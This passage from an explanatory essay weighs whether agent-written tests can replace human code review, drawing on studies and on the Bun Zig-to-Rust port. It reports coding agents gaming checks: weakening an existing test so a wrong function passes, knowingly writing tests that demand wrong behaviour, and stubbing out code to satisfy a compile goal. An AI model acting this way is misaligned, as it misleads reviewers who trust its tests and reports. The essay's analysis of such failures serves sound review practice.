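-    assert discount(8000) == 300
+    assert discount(8000) >= 0
+
+def test_discount_is_capped():
+    assert discount(15000) == 1000
```

The reviewer has to confirm that the new test checks the requirement, that its expected value is right, that it can fail, and that the agent hasn't weakened an existing test.

The expected value is right, because 10% of the 10,000 cents above the threshold is 1,000. The reviewer has to work this out from the request, not by running the agent's function. The test can also fail, because an empty function would return nothing instead of 1,000.

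Despite its name, the test doesn't check the limit. The old function had no limit and also returned 1,000 for this bill. A bill of 20,000 cents would have tested the limit, because the discount would be 1,500 without it.

The edit to `test_discount` is worse. The agent replaced an exact answer with a condition that almost any function meets, and its new code suggests why:

```python
    if total > 5000:
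        return min(total // 10, 1000)
    return 0
```

The agent has gone back to taking 10% of the whole bill. Its function returns 800 for a bill of 8,000 cents, so the original test would have failed, but both tests in the patch pass. To find this out, the reviewer had to do some arithmetic and read the old function and the old test, even though the new tests contain only two short assertions.

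### How many tests agents write

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three coding agents write new ones. The table gives averages per project.

| Author of the tests | Tests | Lines of test code | Line coverage | Mutants killed | Vacuous tests |
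|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 299 | 2,277 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 162 | 1,575 | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 536 | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| Human developers | 263 | 1,485 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% |

All three agents' test suites had higher coverage and killed more mutants than the human suites, but Claude Code and Cursor did this with many narrow tests. Claude Code's suites covered 2.2 lines of the program per test and Cursor's covered 3.7, compared with 8.5 for the human suites and 11.6 for Codex's.

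Pasternak and colleagues write that Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many tests as people did, which seems inconsistent with averages of 299 tests for Claude Code and 263 for people. A few Python projects with very large human-written suites may explain the difference. In C++, Claude Code averaged 219 tests and people averaged 49. In Rust, the averages were 165 and 60. The number of lines is probably a better measure of how much a reviewer has to read, and Claude Code's suites had about one and a half times as many lines as the human ones.

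Generated tests don't always give reviewers more to read. Codex's suites were about a third as long as the human ones and still killed more mutants. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, though, Codex only roughly matched the human suites, and the other agents' results also fell faster than people's as projects grew.

The projects already worked, so tests that matched the existing code were usually right, but Pasternak and colleagues still found bad oracles in the finished test suites from 11.1% of 675 further Codex runs. In some of these runs, the agent had recognised that the code's behaviour was wrong and written a test that required it anyway. In 15.3% of the 675 runs, the agent had left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped behaviour it should have tested. Pasternak and colleagues advise treating agents' test suites as drafts that need careful review and measurement.

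### What agents change in real projects

In everyday work, an agent usually adds to an existing test suite. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, 18,375 of which showed traces of a coding agent. It compared changes of similar size within the same repository, because agents were more common in projects that test less. Without that adjustment, pull requests with and without traces of an agent appeared to change tests equally often.

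Of the agent-supported pull requests, 55.0% changed test code, compared with 45.8% of the others. When a change touched both the program and its tests, tests made up 49.8% of the changed lines in agent-supported work, compared with 44% in the rest. Someone who reads such an agent-supported change in full therefore reads about twice as many lines as someone who reads only the program.

The agents' new tests looked much like the developers' own. They averaged 12.1 lines, compared with 12.5, and tests with assertions had about 2.4 of them in both groups. Of the agents' tests, 6.4% had no check of any kind, compared with 10.6% of human tests. Part of that gap may exist only because people more often put their checks in separate helper functions, which the researchers didn't count. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 44.5% of the lines in the classes they ran, compared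 with 55.6% for human tests, but only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups.

The larger difference was in changes to existing tests. For every 100 pull requests, 7 to 10 more added a test when an agent was involved than when one wasn't, 5 to 8 fewer modified one, and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. Edits like the one to `test_discount` should therefore be less common than a reviewer might fear. When agents modified tests, they removed the last check from 0.79% of them, compared with 0.49% for people. A few projects accounted for most of these losses, and Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data can't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

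The number of assertions is also a poor guide to how demanding they are. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) classed an assertion as strong if it checked something specific, such as an exact value, and weak if it checked only that a result existed or was true. Among the Python assertions their tool recognised, 88.1% of those written by people and 85.4% of those written by agents were strong. But the tool couldn't read the plain `assert` style that many Python projects use, and they concede that this invalidates a direct comparison.

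The same study reports almost twice the variety of edge cases, such as zero, empty lists and missing values, in agents' tests as in human ones. This result is also shaky, because the tool found readable assertions in about 16% of the agents' files and only 7% of the human ones. The agents may just have had more files with readable tests. Agents' files also contained more patterns that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next, such as random numbers, though the reported rates count suspicious code rather than tests that gave inconsistent results. If those tests are unreliable, reviewers will spend time on them long after the merge.

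### How much reviewing people do

Reviewers paid less attention to tests than to other code even before agents wrote the tests. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 300,000 code reviews and interviewed 12 developers. Reviewers were less likely to discuss test files than production files when a change contained both. The developers often needed to move between a test and the code it exercised to understand either, and they found this hard.

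The best measurements of code review when developers use AI come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software firm. The firm's technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many.

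The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Volume also tripled, so roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review. AI reviewers went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

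A silent approval could come from a reviewer who checked a good set of tests and found nothing to add, or from one who had stopped reading. Teams did not revert (undo) merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a fault doesn't lead to a revert if nobody has noticed it, or if somebody repairs it months later.

Timing data are no easier to interpret. When developers at the company began using AI, the average review time for their pull requests rose by about 12%, while the average size rose by about 37%. In the Java repositories, half of the agent-supported pull requests were merged within 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the others. These figures measure elapsed time, and a reviewer may spend most of it on other work. The typical Java repository had only three contributors, so in many cases there may have been no separate reviewer.

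Whether a change gets reviewed may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

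No study appears to measure separately how much work it takes to review generated tests. That would require an experiment in which people review the same patches with and without the tests, and researchers record how long they spend and which faults they miss. Until someone runs one, the claim that generated tests save reviewers time is a plausible guess.

### Approving examples before seeing the code

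A team can also reduce the work by asking a person about a few well-chosen tests instead of all of them. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced a tool called TiCoder that does this before the person sees any code:

1. A model writes several versions of the requested function and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every version.
3. It picks the test that divides the versions most evenly and asks the person whether that test is right.
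4. It discards the versions that contradict the answer, then asks about another test if necessary.
5. It shows the remaining versions together with the approved tests.

To choose a test, it divides the smaller group of versions by the larger:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\min(\text{versions that pass},\ \text{versions that fail})}{\max(\text{versions that pass},\ \text{versions that fail})}$$

In the CodeT example, six of the ten versions of `discount` are right and four are wrong. A test that expects 800 cents off a bill of 8,000 passes on four versions and fails on six, so it scores 0.67. A test that expects nothing off a bill of 3,000 passes on all ten and scores 0. TiCoder shows the owner the test with the bill of 8,000. The owner can answer that 800 is wrong without reading any Python, and TiCoder then discards the four faulty versions.

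Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the idea on 15 programmers. Each did three small tasks, deciding each time which of several generated functions, if any, was correct. For one task they simply saw five functions. For another they first judged whether two tests were right, and for the third they filled in the tests' expected results themselves.

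| What participants did first | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judged two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Filled in two expected results | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Judging tests led to significantly more correct decisions, and both kinds of question reduced the reported load. The extra step didn't noticeably slow people down, and the differences in time could be due to chance. The researchers chose tasks whose tests exposed one or two of the wrong functions, so results would probably be worse when a model writes less useful tests.

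People also made mistakes about the tests. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the answer, half of them wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a 3 if the model had proposed it. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct version of the function, and the researchers recommend letting people skip a question they are unsure about.

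Like CodeT, TiCoder does little to catch a misreading that the versions share. If all ten took 10% of the whole bill, every test would score zero, and TiCoder would be no more likely to ask about the bill of 8,000 than about any other. The method also works better for functions with simple inputs and outputs, because a person can't judge a test at a glance if it needs elaborate setup.

### Reading tests first and flagging edited ones

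Reading the tests in a finished patch before the code is one way to make sure somebody looks at them. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 93 developers, using code that was not AI-generated. Those who started with the tests found the same share of defects in the production code and more defects in the tests, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the production code. When a patch's tests are meant to replace some of the reading, finding more faulty tests may justify missing some maintainability problems, provided someone else looks at the design.

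A computer can do some of the checking before the reviewer starts. If it runs the new tests on the old code, `test_discount_is_capped` passes, so that test doesn't test the change. If it runs the old tests on the new code, the original `test_discount` fails, and the agent has to explain why it edited that test. The failure may be legitimate, as with the service charge, but the reviewer now has a specific question to answer. The computer can also pick out vacuous tests so nobody spends time reading them.

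Milanese and colleagues suggest checking whether each modified test still contains an assertion. This check is quick, but a weak assertion such as `discount(8000) >= 0` would pass it, so a reviewer should also see the old and new versions of every edited test, and every deleted test. Agents edit and delete tests less often than people do, so there should be few to review.

The list leaves out tests that an agent should have changed but didn't. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents were good at repairing failing tests and worst at updating tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour. They propose that agents report which existing tests run the changed code and whether they updated each one.

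## When tests can stand in for reading the code

Even if a computer picks out the suspicious tests, a team still has to decide which passing changes a person should read. Reading costs money whether or not it finds a fault, so the decision depends on how many faults reading would catch and how much each would have cost.

### A rule for deciding what to read

Let *w* be the chance that a passing program is wrong, *c* the share of such faults that the reader would catch, *L* the average loss from a fault that reaches users, and *R* the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile when

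$$w \times c \times L > R$$

Suppose 5% of changes that pass the tests are wrong, a reader catches half of those, and reading one change costs $50 in time. The reader then catches a fault in 2.5% of changes, so each fault caught costs the team $2,000. Reading saves money if the average fault would cost more than that to miss.

The misread `discount` function takes an extra 5 dollars off an 80-dollar bill. If the restaurant has 100 such bills a week, the loss passes the 2,000-dollar threshold only if nobody notices the fault for more than four weeks.

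None of the inputs is easy to know. Estimates of *w* in earlier sections included 2.9% for AtCoder's accepted programs and 11% for agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, which would put the threshold at about $3,400 and $900 respectively. A team can estimate its own rate by thoroughly checking a sample of accepted changes. *c* is harder to estimate, because the tests have already removed the easy faults and reviewers are inconsistent. With the reviewers' consent, a team could plant faults that pass the suite and count how many the reviewers find.

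The loss is usually the hardest to estimate because rare disasters can dominate the average. Suppose 99 faults in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $500,000. The average is about $5,100, well above the threshold. But a team that has seen 50 faults has a 61% chance of never having seen the expensive kind, in which case it would conclude that reading the code isn't worth the cost.

If a typical fault would cost a million dollars, as one might in security software, skipping a $50 review makes sense only if fewer than one in 10,000 changes that pass the tests is wrong. By the Rule of Three, a team would have to check about 30,000 accepted changes and find none wrong to be confident that the error rate is that low. Few teams could check that many, so StrongDM's rule against reading code is bold for a company that sells access-management software.

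### The Bun port

Tests should be most useful when a good suite already exists and the new program only has to do what an old one does. Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, came close to meeting these conditions in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has an interest in the result.

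He wanted to get rid of recurring memory bugs, such as using memory after the program has released it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, while Zig relies on the programmer to avoid them.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests and made nearly 1.4 million checks. Willison (2026) calls the test suite a crucial enabling factor because it could serve as a conformance suite, which any implementation has to pass.

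Sumner merged the port after every test passed on six platforms. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that they were running. The expected results predated the Rust code, so the model couldn't have based them on its own mistakes. But the agents could see the tests and kept revising the code until it passed. The test cases were also chosen by hand, so passing them doesn't put a bound on how often Bun will fail in use.

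The tests were only part of the procedure. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each change, two further instances of Claude looked for faults without seeing the author's reasoning. In one case, they found that the new code compiled but freed memory that a library was still using.

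Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days. At one point, the agents had been told to make the code compile, and they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He also read "a lot of the code" beside the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. With more than a million added lines, he could not have read it all closely in that time.

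### What went wrong afterwards

By July, Sumner knew of 19 *regressions* (faults in things that had worked before) and had fixed them all. He attributes most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A person comparing the two versions could easily miss such a fault, so *c* may have been low for the reading he did.

One of these faults was in a check that also carried out a necessary step. Zig always runs the code inside `assert`, but Rust leaves the code inside `debug_assert!` out of release builds. The release build therefore skipped the step, which broke automatic reloading in some web projects. The debug build worked, so only a test of the release build could have exposed the fault.

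Another fault was easier to find by reading the code than by testing it. An agent had set a storage block to 64 entries instead of 2,048 and described the number in a comment as a stand-in until a later phase. The change lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. An ordinary test would be unlikely to create that many names, but a reader who saw the comment would probably have asked whether the later phase had happened.

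More regressions appeared after the first stable release of the Rust version, Bun 1.4.0. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the release notes for the next version, lists at least 15 of them. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less were cut off early. The notes don't attribute these regressions to the port. Many may have other causes, since Bun's notes for version 1.4 also report new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026), released a day after 1.4.1, reports fixes for two more regressions, at least one of which 1.4.1 had introduced.

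Version 1.4.1 also fixed a security weakness. Bun's `fetch` function could check a website's certificate against a name supplied in the request instead of the one in the web address. In the notes, Bun's developers call this an insecure default and urge anyone whose application takes that name from users to upgrade. Node.js, the older program that Bun is designed to replace, has its own `fetch`, which uses the name in the web address. Comparing the two functions on a request that supplied a different name would therefore have exposed the weakness, but comparing Bun's `fetch` with Node's `https` module would not have, because that module behaves as Bun's `fetch` did before the fix.

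In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be trusted with a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Kelley created Zig and writes with open hostility towards Sumner, but the objection is a good one, because any gaps in the suite before the port were still there afterwards.

It is weaker against the port as a whole, because Sumner didn't rely only on the test suite. Many of the old bugs were memory errors, which the Rust compiler can now catch without a test. Sumner also said that some regressions were unavoidable in a change of this size. The tests made it likely that most existing behaviour had survived, and the team then had to find and fix the regressions.

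Whether reading every line would have been worthwhile depends on how much the regressions cost. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and is paid $100 an hour. Reading a million lines would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and cost $250,000. If the reviewer caught half of the 19 known regressions, the review would pay for itself only if each one caught would have cost more than about $26,000 on average. If all 15 later regressions also came from the port, that threshold would fall to about $15,000. Undiscovered faults could lower it further.

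Reading only a small part of the code could be much better value. About 27,000 lines, or 4% of the Rust code, are in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer must ensure some of the memory safety that the compiler normally checks. Reading those lines at the same speed would take about 68 hours and cost 6,800 dollars, although the reader would also need to look at some of the surrounding code.

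### Comparing the new version with the old

Bun's test suite compared the two versions only on inputs that somebody had thought to include. A team that has both programs can also use differential testing, which runs them on any number of new inputs and treats the old version's output as the expected result. Using the old version this way supports the premises that the expected results are right and that they are independent of the new code.

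Testing with randomly generated files would probably have caught another of Bun's regressions. The Zig version ignored a spare byte at the end of certain text files, while the Rust version crashed. About half of such files, if generated at random, would have an odd number of bytes and so end with a spare one.

The method also works for changes that are meant to alter behaviour. If the restaurant raises the threshold for its service charge from six people to eight, the old and new functions should give different results only for parties of six and seven. A computer can compare them on 200,000 bills in moments, and the reviewer need only look at the bills where the results differ.

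Comparing a rewritten program with the old one doesn't reveal faults that both share. For instance, the Rust version of Bun inherited an off-by-one error from the Zig code. A new feature has no old version to compare with, but another program may serve as the reference. Version 1.4 of Bun, for example, added 1,517 tests from the Node.js suite.

### Property-based tests and fuzzing

If there is no program to compare with, a team can check the properties in the `split_bill` docstring on random bills. Programmers call this a *property-based test*:

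```python
from random import randint

for _ in range(1000):
    total, people = randint(0, 100_000), randint(1, 20)
    shares = split_bill(total, people)
    assert len(shares) == people
    assert sum(shares) == total
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

Special tools also look for the simplest input that makes a test fail. For the original `split_bill`, that input might be one cent split between two people, which is much easier to investigate than a bill of 73,418 cents split among 17.

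Such a test supports the premises that the suite would fail a wrong program and that the code wasn't fitted to the suite. Its few lines are also quick to review, but each one is needed. Without the check on the number of shares, a function that returned the whole bill as a single share would pass, since that share adds up to the total and there are no other shares for it to differ from.

Fuzzing often checks a weaker property, that the program doesn't crash. After the port, Sumner's team began fuzzing every parser in Bun (the code that reads formats such as JavaScript and CSS) around the clock. The parsers had run 100 billion times by July, which led to about 15 pull requests. Claude proposed the fixes and people reviewed them. But a parser that misread a file without crashing could still pass.

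### Releasing to a few users first

A *staged release* gives a new version to a small group first, and the team watches for trouble before extending it to everyone. Real use can reveal faults that the test suite misses, and a fault does less damage when fewer customers have it. For example, a fault that would cost $10,000 in its first week if every customer had it would cost about $100 if only 1% did. With the earlier figures of 5% and 50%, reading the change would save $2.50 on average, far less than the $50 it costs.

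Sumner treated merging the port and releasing it as separate decisions. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison later found a preview of Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code, before the stable release of Bun 1.4.0.

The cloud company Prisma tested the preview against problems it had already encountered. Its service pauses customers' programs when they are idle, and after a pause the old Bun treated dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. Prisma also had a script that reproduced a memory leak in the old version and could also be run on the new one. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled these failures "perfectly".

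The early users still didn't expose everything, as the regressions in 1.4.0 show. Claude Code is only one program, so it may never have needed the Bun features that broke. Monitoring also has to detect the fault, and the restaurant might not notice one missing cent in a bill. Even if monitoring catches the fault, withdrawing the new version won't get the payroll back once a visitor has downloaded it.

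### Proof and its specification

A *machine-checked proof* can cover every input. Somebody writes the requirement in formal logic, and a person or model writes a proof that the code meets it. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step. For `split_bill`, with a bill of *t* cents, *n* people and a list of shares *s*, the requirement could be

$$\forall\, t \ge 0,\; n \ge 1:\quad |s| = n \;\wedge\; \sum_i s_i = t \;\wedge\; \max_i s_i - \min_i s_i \le 1$$

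If the checker is sound and the code runs as the proof assumes, nobody has to read the code to know that it meets this requirement once the checker accepts the proof. This establishes the premise that a wrong program would fail, but only if "wrong" means violating the formula. If the formula's author left out |*s*| = *n*, a model could prove that returning the whole bill as one share is correct. Somebody therefore still has to compare the formula with what the restaurant wants.

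That comparison saves time only if the formula is much easier to check than the code. For `split_bill` it isn't, because the function is only a few lines long. A file-compression program might have thousands of lines, while its main requirement, that decompressing a file gives back the original, fits on one. But a program that returned every file unchanged would also meet that requirement, so the specification would also need a condition on how much smaller the files should become.

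### Where practitioners disagree

Defenders of the Bun port stress the procedure rather than the tests alone. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) calls the decision serious and well executed, citing the translation guide, the analysis of memory use and the three-file trial. On this view, Sumner's attention was better spent on the process that produced the code than on reviewing each line.

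Liu (2026) is more concerned about what happens when something breaks. Two days after the merge, he wrote that no human had fully read the port's 6,755 commits, so an engineer investigating a strange fault would be working on a system that nobody had ever understood. Sumner's answer is that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because it is a close translation. That is plausible for now, but it will become less true as his team rewrites the code in a more natural Rust style. His answer also doesn't help a team whose agents write a new program from scratch.

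The decision rule can account for Liu's objection. If reading a change today saves an average of 30 dollars in later debugging, the net cost of reading falls from 50 dollars to 20, and the threshold loss falls from 2,000 dollars to 800.

Many experienced developers read some changes closely and others hardly at all. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the 2025 writings of four early users of coding agents and found that these developers matched the depth of their review to the risk. All four held themselves fully responsible for the agent's code, but they understood that responsibility differently. Willison took it to mean delivering code proven to work, which good tests might achieve. Hashimoto wanted a final human judgement before release. Steinberger looked after the architecture and checked the rest selectively,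 while Ronacher emphasised that a developer can't pass ownership to the AI.

Ververs and colleagues also surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed, whether or not they used agents themselves, that developers should be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. Among those who used agents, 69% were willing to take some risks to get the most out of AI tools. The sample was mostly German and not representative, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

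Accountability matters to the decision rule because the person who saves 50 dollars by not reading the code may not be the one who loses money when it fails. If only customers bear the loss, a developer who considers only their own costs will read too little, even if every figure in the calculation is right.
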